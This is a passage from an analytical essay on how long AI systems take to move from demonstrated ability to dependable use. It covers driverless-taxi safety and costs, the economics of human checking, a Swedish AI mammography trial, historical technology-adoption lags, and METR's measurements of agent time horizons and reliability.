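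It is harder to decide which human drivers Waymo should be compared with. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, but someone choosing between a Waymo and a careful taxi driver would want a comparison with taxi drivers. The New York group Impact NYC compared Waymo with the city's for-hire drivers and concluded that Waymo had more crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says the claim is wrong. Waymo says that no public source gives both crashes and miles for taxi drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

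California's own figures count any contact, however slight, so they can't be compared with the police figures for human drivers. Hubbard reports 201 Waymo collisions in the state in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the state has published data in this form. The previous quarter had 291 collisions over fewer miles. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that dividing crashes by miles is a big improvement on a bare count, but that the result still depends on matching the places, roads and conditions.

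### How checking lowers the bar

How reliable a system must be depends on what a failure costs and on whether anyone can catch it. Let *V* be the value of a task done right, compared with not using the system at all, and *L* the loss when the system gets it wrong. If it succeeds with probability *p* and nobody checks its work, the average gain per task is

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero when

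*p* > *L* ÷ (*V* + *L*)

For a task worth $10, the success rate needed to break even rises quickly with the cost of a mistake.

| Loss from a failure | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| $1 | 9% |
| $10 | 50% |
| $90 | 90% |
| $990 | 99% |
| $9,990 | 99.9% |

Now suppose that someone checks each result at a cost of *k* and catches a share *c* of the failures before they do any harm. Using the system then pays when

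*p* > ((1 − *c*)*L* + *k*) ÷ (*V* + (1 − *c*)*L*)

The value of a check depends heavily on how many failures it catches. For the $10 task with a $990 loss, a system without a check must succeed 99% of the time to be worth using. A $1 check that catches every failure lowers the required success rate to 10%. If the check catches 99% of failures, the required rate is 55%, and if it catches 90%, the required rate is 92%.

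A check prevents an average loss of (1 − *p*)*cL* per task, so it is no longer worth the money once that loss is less than the cost of the check, *k*. With the $1 check that catches 90% of failures, this happens at a success rate of about 99.9%. Between 92% and 99.9%, the system earns most when a person checks its work. In the earlier example, the prescription reader's success rate passed 99.9% between 2005, when the pharmacies bought it, and 2010, when they stopped routine checks.

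In reality, *c* doesn't stay constant as the system improves. IIHS notes that drivers who supervise partly automated cars get tired from the monotony and tend to trust the system too much. A person who would stay alert for mistakes that happen every day may well miss one that happens every six months.

AI coding assistants were useful early because their suggestions are fairly easy to check. A programmer can read a suggestion, run it against tests and throw it away if it fails. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that software developers were widely using the assistants within one to four years of their release. However, tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and reading code carefully can take nearly as long as writing it. As the assistants write longer stretches of code, *k* goes up and *c* probably goes down.

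Computer-checked proofs are close to the ideal case. A mathematician or an AI model writes a proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean confirms that every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The program rejects any proof with a gap, so a failed attempt wastes only computing time. A model that solves some problem once in a hundred attempts would be too unreliable to use as an unattended agent, but over 500 independent attempts it has a better than 99% chance of producing a proof that passes. A person still has to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem, but that is usually much less work than checking the proof.

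Self-driving taxis are at the other end of the scale. Only a safety driver can check the system at driving speed, and one costs about as much as the taxi driver the system was supposed to replace. Because *k* is so close to *V*, even a car that hardly ever needs help earns almost nothing. Waymo keeps the cost of checking low by having remote staff help only when a car signals for it.

### Cost and empty miles

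Removing the driver saves a wage but adds other costs. IIHS mentions the expensive sensors on driverless cars, which even a minor bump can damage. Waymo has greatly cut the price of its lasers, but a company with paying customers still has to recover the price of each car from the miles it drives with passengers.

Hubbard found that 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider in the car, up from 41.1% in the second quarter. The average ride was 4.25 miles, but the fleet drove about 8.2 miles for each ride. For every dollar Waymo spends per mile driven, it therefore spends $1.92 per passenger mile, up from $1.70 a quarter earlier. That 13% increase comes entirely from the larger share of miles driven without a rider.

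If, for illustration, a driverless car cost $100,000 more than an ordinary taxi and lasted 250,000 miles, the extra cost would be 40 cents a mile. At the third quarter's rate of empty driving, that would be about 77 cents per passenger mile, or a little over $3 a ride. A human driver's wage for the same ride could easily be more, so the extra cost wouldn't necessarily make the business unprofitable. But it would limit where the service is profitable, because cars in a quiet suburb drive farther empty between customers.

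Human taxis drive around empty too, so part of this cost comes with any taxi service. The increase may also be temporary. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that the freeway pause may have left them badly spread out. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, Hubbard says. So far, many San Francisco riders seem willing to pay more for a Waymo than for a car with a driver, according to Zipper.

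### How Cruise lost its permission to drive

Waymo's rival Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was also carrying passengers in San Francisco without a driver. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in the city hit a pedestrian, who landed underneath a Cruise car. The car then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her 20 feet. A human driver would probably not have moved. Pulling over is sensible after almost any other crash, so this is a good example of a rare failure that engineers don't find until it happens.

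California suspended Cruise's permits that month. One crash is weak evidence of a failure rate, and another driver had caused this one. Cruise's account of the crash did the company at least as much damage as the crash itself. Zipper writes that California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had been less than truthful about what happened, and that Cruise paid the victim roughly $10 million in a settlement. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024, 14 months after the crash.

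Regulators depend on companies for nearly everything they know about driverless cars. According to IIHS, US rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, so outsiders can't work out a crash rate unless the company volunteers its mileage, and only Waymo does. If a company hides something from a regulator that can't measure safety itself, the regulator loses its main reason to believe the company's other figures. Cruise's case also shows that dependable use can end, since anyone who had dated the arrival of driverless taxis from its launch would have had to withdraw that date.

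### How long a medical trial takes

Medicine has a stricter route to permission, and the best recent example is a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. In Sweden two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, The Lancet, January 2026) reports what happened when software decided whether each mammogram needed one reader or two, and marked suspicious spots for them. Between April 2021 and December 2022 the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or the usual one.

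The main measure was interval cancers, those diagnosed within about two years of a screening that had not found them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Because these cancers are rare, the trial had to be large, and even so it had only roughly 82 with AI and 93 without. The researchers had set out to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method narrowly passed.

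ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% as a reduction that AI brought about. The trial doesn't establish that, because the interval includes no reduction at all. The evidence on cancers found at screening is stronger. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual method, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* adds that the radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

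A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the software never had to meet the standard for working alone. It shifted checking from women at low risk to women at high risk. This arrangement made it possible to run the trial with a program that did not give its top score to about one in eight of the cancers radiologists had found in Larsen's Norwegian sample.

Four years and nine months passed between the first woman's enrolment and the publication of the main result. More clinics could have shortened the 20 months of enrolment, but not the two-year wait for missed cancers to appear. Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that the trial used Transpara 1.7.0. When the main result came out, clinics had already been able to buy version 2.1, which the trial had not tested, since December 2024. Larsen and colleagues' comparison suggests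 that the newer version is better at finding cancers, but the comparison used old images and can't show how radiologists would work with the software.

Moving a system to a new place can matter as much as changing its version. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography software in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services, the software caught 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, with slightly more false alarms. These figures are lower than the Swedish ones partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months, so more missed cancers came to light. When the researchers ran the software live at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, the new images differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset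 the score at which the software raises an alarm.

### Are the remaining delays technical or institutional?

Bengio and colleagues report a delay of one to four years for coding assistants, while medical AI that matches human accuracy in research often needs three to five more years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training doctors. The Swedish trial alone took about that long. They also cite experts who expect driverless cars to still be limited in 2030 because of cultural resistance, infrastructure and regulation. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise and money to integrate AI into their work.

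AI adoption in Europe is similarly uneven. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that more than 40% of EU enterprises in information and communication, and in professional, scientific and technical work, were using AI by 2025, with lower shares in other industries. Much of the work in those two industries is text and code that the person who asked for it can check.

Experts disagree about whether these gaps will close quickly. Some expect organisations to move fast once they see competitors gain from AI. Others think organisations and regulators take years to adapt, however good the technology is.

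Costa (2026) argues in *The Deployment Wall* that today's models are capable enough for most business uses, and that projects fail because of scattered data, access rights, security rules, oversight, untrained staff and running costs. He cites a finding from an MIT project that about 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit. He describes six stages that a project must pass, from choosing a model to producing value, and it can fail at each one. If 60% of the projects that reached each stage passed it, fewer than 5% would pass all six.

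That arithmetic reproduces the failure rate, but it would do so whichever stages the losses occurred in, including one where the model made too many mistakes. Costa says his stage-by-stage figures are illustrative. He also works for HCLTech, an IT services company, and such companies make money by helping clients with the problems he describes.

A larger difficulty is that several of his institutional obstacles exist because models are unreliable. He lists error monitoring, ways to pass a case to a human, and clear responsibility for failures. A company needs far less of all three if its software fails once in a million tasks rather than once in fifty. Regulation is similar. Sweden's researchers spent nearly five years on their trial because no quicker method could show how many cancers the new way of working would miss. A survey would probably record those years as a regulatory delay.

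Some delays wouldn't shrink with a better model. A hospital with records in three incompatible systems would have to connect them even if the model were perfect. Waymo had a driverless service in Phoenix in 2020 but needed almost six more years to reach 14 cities. In that time it had to map streets, buy cars and apply for permits as well as improve its software.

Much of what holds back driverless cars is still technical, though. Liu says that about 95% of the situations in which a driverless car crashes or gives up control would be routine for a person. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and many Waymos stopped and blocked major junctions. The cars already had California's permission and paying passengers, so a lack of either can't explain why they stopped.

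## How long other techniques and technologies took

Chain-of-thought prompting took 2 years and 8 months to go from a measured demonstration to a first product, while driverless taxis opened to the public 15 years after Stanley's desert race. Two cases are too few to tell which is typical. Researchers have timed many other technologies, and their best-known averages range from 7 to 45 years, largely because they chose different start and finish events.

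### Software methods and university research

In 1985 Samuel Redwine and William Riddle published a study of software techniques from the 1960s and 1970s, such as the Unix operating system and structured programming, a disciplined way of laying out code. They divided each history into six phases: basic research, formulating the concept, developing it, trying it inside the group that built it, trying it outside that group, and popularisation. Pfleeger (1998), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, reports that techniques took 17 years on average to go from a formulated concept to being ready for popularisation. The fastest took 11 years and the slowest 23. A finished technology took 7.5 years on average to become widely available.

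Of the 14 Redwine and Riddle cases that Locklear (2019) reviews in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, only six had reached popularisation by 1985. An average time to popularisation must therefore either leave out the unfinished cases or rely on estimates for them. Locklear also starts the 23-year case at basic research, one phase earlier than Pfleeger does. Pfleeger criticises Redwine and Riddle for using "technology" loosely, so that a single operating system and the whole field of compiler construction each counted as one case.

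Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, started measuring from a much later point. He asked research executives at 76 large American manufacturers about products and processes they had introduced between 1975 and 1985 and couldn't have developed without recent university research, at least not without a long delay. On average, 7 years passed between the last finding the company needed and the first sale. The figure was 4.2 years for instruments, 8.8 for drugs and 9.8 for metals. Larger companies were slower, by about 3.8 years for each extra $10 billion in annual sales.

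Mansfield counted only research from the 15 years before a product's launch, so his data can't contain a longer lag. This limit may not matter much, since he cites an earlier study without it that found a lag of 7.2 years. His choice to measure from the last finding a product needed probably matters more. Measured that way, the lag for OpenAI's o1 would start when the company made the last necessary finding, and would be shorter than 2 years and 8 months.

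### Medicine's 17 years

People often say that medical research takes 17 years to reach patients. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on such lags and found that three well-known estimates of 17 years measured different things. One was the sum of average durations for separate stages, taken from separate studies. Another came from tracing papers on the care of newborn babies back through four generations of citations. The third was for the time from a drug's discovery to its sale, and 17 years is the top of that range in the review's table, where the mean is 12.

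Another problem with the sum of stages is that one of its inputs was a range of 6 to 13 years. Allowing for the whole range changes the total from 17 years to between 17 and 23. The sum was also the only estimate in the review that ended with doctors using the treatment.

Doctors don't always wait for evidence, either. Morris and colleagues mention that clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks became a standard recommendation six years after a review of the evidence supported them. Doctors gave another drug, lidocaine, as a preventive for 25 years with no evidence that it worked, and it never became a dependable treatment for that purpose despite its wide use.

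### New technologies in 166 countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries. It found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, the longest of the well-known averages.

Comin and Hobijn inferred most of these adoption dates because nobody had recorded them. Use of a new technology usually grows steeply at first and then levels off, so a steep curve suggests a recent arrival. In a 2008 draft, they illustrate this with steam and motor ships, which they date from a 1788 patent. They estimate that the United States adopted the ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. The lag for this technology therefore ranges from 25 to 171 years across these four countries.

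The draft's average was 47 years but its median was 35, because a minority of very slow cases pulled the average up. Comin and Hobijn also discarded almost a third of their estimates, which implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented. Their average helps predict when an invention will reach most of the world, but not when it will work well in the country that invented it.

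### Electric motors in factories

Economists often compare computers and AI with electricity, following the historian Paul David. In *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990), David measures electricity's spread from the first central power stations in 1881. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and half around 1920.

BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* reports that electric motors were driving factory machines within about two years of the first power stations. But a steam-powered factory had a single huge engine turning a steel shaft that ran the length of the building, with the machines arranged around it, and an owner who replaced the engine with one big motor gained little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor and laying out the factory to suit the work, which often meant building a new factory.

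*Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, links the delays to causes outside the factory, namely the need for better power transmission and better access to finance. It puts electricity's share of factory power at 80% by 1930.

These three percentages fit a steady trend. In 1899 factories got one unit of electric power for every 19 from other sources. The ratio was about 1 to 1 by 1920 and 4 to 1 by 1930, so it doubled roughly every five years in both periods. In 1899 electric motors were four or five doublings away from supplying half the power, but someone looking at them then could easily have concluded that they had stalled.

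| What the researchers timed | Cases | Start event | Finish event | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software techniques (Redwine and Riddle) | 14, six of them finished | Someone formulates the concept | Ready for popularisation | 17 years on average |
| Products from university research (Mansfield) | 76 companies | Last finding the company needed | First sale | 7 years on average |
| Medical research (Morris and colleagues) | 23 papers | Varies | Varies | Often quoted as 17 years |
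| Technologies spreading between countries (Comin and Hobijn) | 15 technologies, 166 countries | Invention | A country adopts it | 45 years on average |
| Electric motors in US factories (David) | One | First power stations | Half of factory power | About 39 years |

None of these lags ends at dependable use. Most technologies probably reach it sometime between the first sale, where Mansfield stopped measuring, and the wide use that David measured.

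### Brooks's four time scales

In August 2026 Brooks estimated that a research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. By his estimate, well-engineered software then takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. He thinks reshaping an economy takes over 50 years of use at scale. He treats hype as a separate cycle and gives no duration for it. These rough figures are one engineer's judgement, and he supports them with examples rather than a count of cases.

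Brooks's own examples took longer than the 10 to 20 years he gives for research. In March 1985 he and a French team independently published "loop closing", in which a robot recognises a place it has already visited and uses that to correct its map. *Deployment at scale takes decades* says the method took about thirty years to start becoming practical, and gives neural networks about sixty years of research. By contrast, the AI Dungeon players who discovered chain-of-thought prompting had the idea and demonstrated it at almost the same time. Morris and colleagues found very little research on how long the earliest stages take, so measured studies can't settle the question.

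Brooks may be right to separate hype from progress. Expert systems, IBM's Watson and the Hyperloop (a proposed train in a near-vacuum tube) all got a great deal of attention that later faded. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which too much investment produces booms and busts while the underlying technologies keep developing. The model shows how such cycles could happen but doesn't measure how long they last.

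Brooks's figure of 20 years for software depends on a very late end point. Bell Labs began work on Unix in 1969, and Redwine and Riddle dated its popularisation to 1982, 13 years later. Brooks counts to 2012, when Microsoft adopted Linux, a free version of Unix begun in 1991. That is 43 years from the start of Unix, or 21 from the start of Linux. But Microsoft sold the main rival to Linux, so it had good reason to be among the last to adopt it. The nearest measured figure, Redwine and Riddle's 7.5 years from a developed technology to wide availability, is much shorter than 20, though people can have access to software for years without using it.

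Electric motors also seem to have taken somewhat less than 50 years to reshape an economy. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that American manufacturing productivity began to grow much faster after the First World War, as companies adopted factories designed around electric power. That was about 40 years after the first power stations opened, and about 20 years after motors first supplied 5% of factory power.

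### Other AI techniques

Several recent AI techniques reached products much faster than these averages. The table measures the time from an early paper that presented each technique in a recognisable form to when a company put it into a product for the general public. It also includes an older program that never became part of such a product.

| Technique | Start event | Finish event | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
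| Neural machine translation: one network learns to translate whole sentences | Papers from Google and Montreal, September 2014 | Google Translate uses it for Chinese to English, September 2016 | 2 years |
| WaveNet: a network generates speech one tiny slice of sound at a time | DeepMind's paper, September 2016 | Google Assistant's voices, October 2017 | 1 year 1 month |
| Transformers, the network design behind today's language models, in web search | Google's paper, June 2017 | Google Search uses BERT, a transformer, October 2019 | 2 years 4 months |
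| Learning from human preferences: people compare two outputs, and training favours the kind they prefer | OpenAI and DeepMind's paper, June 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 5 years 5 months |
| Diffusion models: a network learns to remove noise, then makes images out of pure noise | Stanford and Berkeley researchers' paper, March 2015 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 7 years 5 months |
| MYCIN: a program chooses antibiotics using rules written with specialists | Successful blind evaluation, 1979 | None | Never finished |

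DeepMind spent most of WaveNet's 13 months making it a thousand times faster. The original program needed about 50 seconds to produce one second of speech, which was too slow for conversation. Learning from human preferences had its first well-known success in teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip, but it became valuable to the public only once language models could hold a conversation.

MYCIN, an expert system (also called a knowledge-based system), did well in testing but never entered routine use. In the 1979 evaluation, specialists who didn't know which advice came from the program rated 65% of its treatment plans acceptable. The ratings for five members of Stanford's medical faculty ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%. But a doctor had to type in answers to a long series of questions, at a time when few hospitals kept patient records on computers. In 1985, according to Locklear's account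 of Redwine and Riddle's cases, knowledge-based systems were still in trials inside the groups that built them.

gentic.news' *The Deployment Atlas* collects more pairs of AI papers and products, but its extremes are unreliable. Its longest lag is nine years, from a paper on "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of their network for each word, to a Chinese model called Kimi K2.6. The French company Mistral had released a model of that kind in December 2023, more than two years earlier. The shortest lag it lists is 583 days, and WaveNet beat that by about six months.

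### How start dates and missing cases distort the averages

The average of the five finished lags in the AI table is about 3 years and 8 months. Choosing different start dates can nearly halve it, even with the same product dates. The count for diffusion models could reasonably start in June 2020, when researchers at Berkeley made their images competitive with those of other methods. The count for transformers in search could start with BERT in October 2018, and the count for learning from human preferences could start in September 2019, when OpenAI first applied it to a language model. With these dates, the average falls to about 1 year and 11 months.

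All of these start dates were chosen in hindsight. In 2015 nobody could tell that the diffusion paper, among thousands of others, would lead to a popular image generator. A historian who works backwards from a success can also nearly always find an earlier precursor. For example, one study in Morris and colleagues' review gives a lag of 306 years for the electrocardiogram, the test that records the heart's electrical activity.

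Working backwards also leaves out the failures. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites research by Contopoulos-Ioannidis on prominent discoveries in basic science with clear potential to treat or prevent disease. Only 25% had led to a clinical trial after 20 years. Where a discovery did lead to a prominent study in people, the median lag was 24 years. Quoting only that median would wrongly suggest that promising discoveries reach medical use slowly but reliably.

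Leaving out cases that are still in progress shortens the estimate. Suppose someone in 2026 examines five hypothetical techniques.

| Technique | Started | Finished | Years taken, or so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2010 | 2014 | 4 |
| B | 2012 | 2018 | 6 |
| C | 2014 | 2022 | 8 |
| D | 2013 | Not yet | 13 |
| E | 2021 | Not yet | 5 |

The three finished techniques took 6 years on average, and their median is also 6. Counting D and E as if they had finished today raises the average to 7.2 years, which is still too low because both are unfinished.

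A better method, which statisticians call the Kaplan–Meier estimate, uses each unfinished case for as long as there is information about it:

1. At year 4, one of the five techniques finished, which leaves 80% unfinished.
2. At year 5, E's record stops, so it drops out of the calculation without counting as a success or a failure.
3. At year 6, one of the three techniques still being followed finished. That leaves two-thirds of the 80%, or about 53%.
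4. At year 8, one of the remaining two finished, which leaves about 27%.

The unfinished share first falls below half at year 8, so the median lag is 8 years rather than 6. The average is harder to estimate because it depends on how long D will take. If each unfinished technique has the same chance of finishing in any year, that chance is about 1 in 12, because the five techniques had 3 successes in 36 combined years of waiting. The average lag would then be 12 years, twice the average for the finished cases alone. If D's developers have given up, there is no meaningful average, and a forecaster needs both the share of techniques that ever finish and the typical lag for those that do.

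The same correction would probably raise Redwine and Riddle's figure of 17 years, since eight of their 14 cases were unfinished. It would also raise the average for AI techniques, but nobody has a full list of the promising papers from 2014 to 2017 that never led to dependable use.

### Are lags getting shorter?

In their 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology 4.3 years sooner after its invention for each decade later that it was invented. The trend had lasted two centuries and was about as strong before 1950 as afterwards. For the spread of technologies between countries, this evidence supports a reader of Brooks's essay who suggested that technology cycles are getting shorter. Brooks had replied that this was the mistake of thinking "this time is different".

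*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a newer study by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extends the data to mobile networks and green energy. It found an average lag of 41 years across 31 technologies and 139 countries. The lag averaged 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. Over a century of inventions, the typical lag fell by about two-thirds worldwide and by about half in advanced economies.

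The change is smaller than the most recent figures suggest. The first commercial 4G service opened in 2009 and the data stop in 2023, so no country in the data could have a lag of more than 14 years. Any country that took longer is missing, and the average covers only 32 of the 139 countries. Fink and colleagues also use different kinds of starting point. For 4G they count from when customers could first use it, but for solar power they count from a laboratory cell in 1954, which helps explain why its lag is 56 years.

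These problems don't explain the whole decline. Oxygen steelmaking, a faster way to turn iron into steel, dates from 1950, so the data could include adoption lags of half a century. But nearly all of the 35 countries with usable estimates adopted it within 27 years, and the average lag was 14 years.

There is less evidence that the earlier stages are speeding up. Mansfield's 7-year lag for 1975 to 1985 is almost the same as the 7.2 years the earlier study found for 1953 to 1973. He later repeated his survey with 77 companies for 1986 to 1994, and a summary of Mansfield (1998), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, says the lag had become significantly shorter.

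An emergency can shorten a lag far more. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examines how a vaccine might take 17 months instead of the usual 17 years. The first vaccines took less than a year from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, with governments paying for factories before the trial results were in. But they relied on decades of earlier vaccine research, so counting from January 2020 covers only the last part of the work.

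### Is software a separate group?

The older studies offer little support for putting software in its own reference class (the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a typical duration), even though software costs almost nothing to copy. In Mansfield's survey, the lag for information processing was 7.0 years, the same as the average for all industries, although the information processing group included companies that made computers. Redwine and Riddle studied only software and still found a lag of 17 years.

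The techniques Redwine and Riddle studied required more people to change how they worked than the recent AI ones did. Structured programming spread only as programmers learned a new way to write code, and Redwine and Riddle list training among the things a new technique needs. They also found that many practitioners felt threatened by changes to work they had done capably for years. When Google replaced its translation software, people typed into the same box as before and had nothing to learn. Most mistranslations also did little harm, so Google could release the new system while it still made many mistakes.

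Factory owners had faced a similar choice. They could quickly replace a steam engine with an electric motor, but the larger gains required a new factory layout. Reasoning models followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale, since few ChatGPT users chose them until the software began selecting a model automatically.

The short lags of one to seven years therefore apply to techniques that a company can add to a service it already runs, for users who can tolerate errors, and not to all software. MYCIN was software too, but it needed doctors to change how they worked, and its mistakes could have killed someone.

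## How far reliability trails ability in present AI agents

An AI agent that books flights or changes a company's files has less room for error than translation software. For agents, the lag that matters is the time between completing a kind of task sometimes and completing it nearly every time. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, publishes the most directly relevant measurements.

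### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person needs, so the horizon measures difficulty rather than how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation arrives at the number:

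1. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and computer security to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, an average that one very slow attempt distorts less.
2. It runs the agent on each task six times, and a program grades the results.
3. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

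Here *α* depends on the agent's ability, and *β* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% horizons are the values of *t* at which *p* is 0.5 and 0.8. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong post by tdo (2025).

Horizons have grown quickly since then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks left that were too hard for the model. METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its task set.

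In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements using much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. At the start of the year, METR (2026) had estimated the doubling time at 196 days since 2019 and 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023.

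The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. Of the 228 tasks in METR's January set, 31 took a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Such an error matters less for lags, because it would shift the 50% and 80% horizons together.

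The tasks are also tidier than most work. Each comes with complete instructions and a result that a program can grade, and nearly all involve software, machine learning or security. The people METR timed were new to each task, and METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who already knew the project would probably have been faster.

### Turning horizons into lags

The Oxford philosopher Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of why agents fail more on longer tasks. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time that a task contains, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by one 50% horizon, *h*:

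*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Solving for *t* gives the longest task the agent completes at any chosen success rate:

*t* = *h* × log₂(1/*p*)

For 80% success, log₂(1/0.8) is about 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. An agent's horizons must therefore grow by a factor of 1/0.32, or about 3.1, before it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks where it now succeeds 50% of the time. That growth takes 1.6 doublings. The lag is the number of doublings times the doubling time. The table uses doubling times of 4 months, close to the recent pace, and 7 months, a little slower than the average since 2019. The last column applies the model to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

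| Success rate | Doublings behind the 50% horizon | Lag, doubling every 4 months | Lag, doubling every 7 months | Longest task for a 40-hour agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 7 months | 11 months | 13 hours |
| 99% | 6.1 | 24 months | 43 months | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 9.4 | 38 months | 66 months | 3.5 minutes |

On this model, an agent that completes half of week-long tasks reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of about half an hour. If the length of tasks agents can complete at a given reliability keeps doubling every four months, agents will complete 99% of week-long tasks two years later.

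These lags assume that the horizons at every success rate double at the same pace. METR expects this because its 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, but it doesn't report a 99% horizon. That would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. By the earlier rule for clean trials, establishing 99% success at a single task length takes about 300 trials without a failure, and METR's January set had 228 tasks across all lengths.

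### Where the half-life model fits badly

For two OpenAI models, the lag between 50% and 80% reliability is longer than the 7 months the half-life model predicts. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, a gap of about 2.5 doublings. The earlier o3 had a 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, a gap of 2.2 doublings. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, these gaps amount to lags of about 9 to 11 months.

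Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant chance of failure. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, endorsed an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added one parameter, *k*, to the model:

*p* = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

This is the half-life model when *k* is 1, but when *k* is below 1, the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Hamilton found values of about 0.37 for people and around 0.6 for AI agents, with little change in the agents' value as models improved. When *k* is below 1, agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. Every lag is also longer, because the number of doublings is divided by *k*.

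METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and the two differ at high success rates. The table compares the lags for a doubling time of four months. The middle column extrapolates from a curve of METR's type that passes through GPT-5's two published horizons.

| Success rate | Half-life model | METR's type of curve, from GPT-5 | Hamilton's model, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 months | 10 months | 11 months |
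| 99% | 24 months | 33 months | 41 months |
| 99.9% | 38 months | 49 months | 63 months |

The disagreement can be even larger. Ord reports that Hamilton's model gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve. That factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or 17 months at the faster pace. Ord slightly prefers Hamilton's model but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. The half-life lags are best read as low estimates, since both of the better-fitting curves give longer ones.

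An agent's failures are also spread unevenly over tasks of the same length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a 50% chance of success on each run, all six runs would have agreed on only about 3% of tasks (2 × 0.5⁶). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's runs on a task agreed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected from independent runs.

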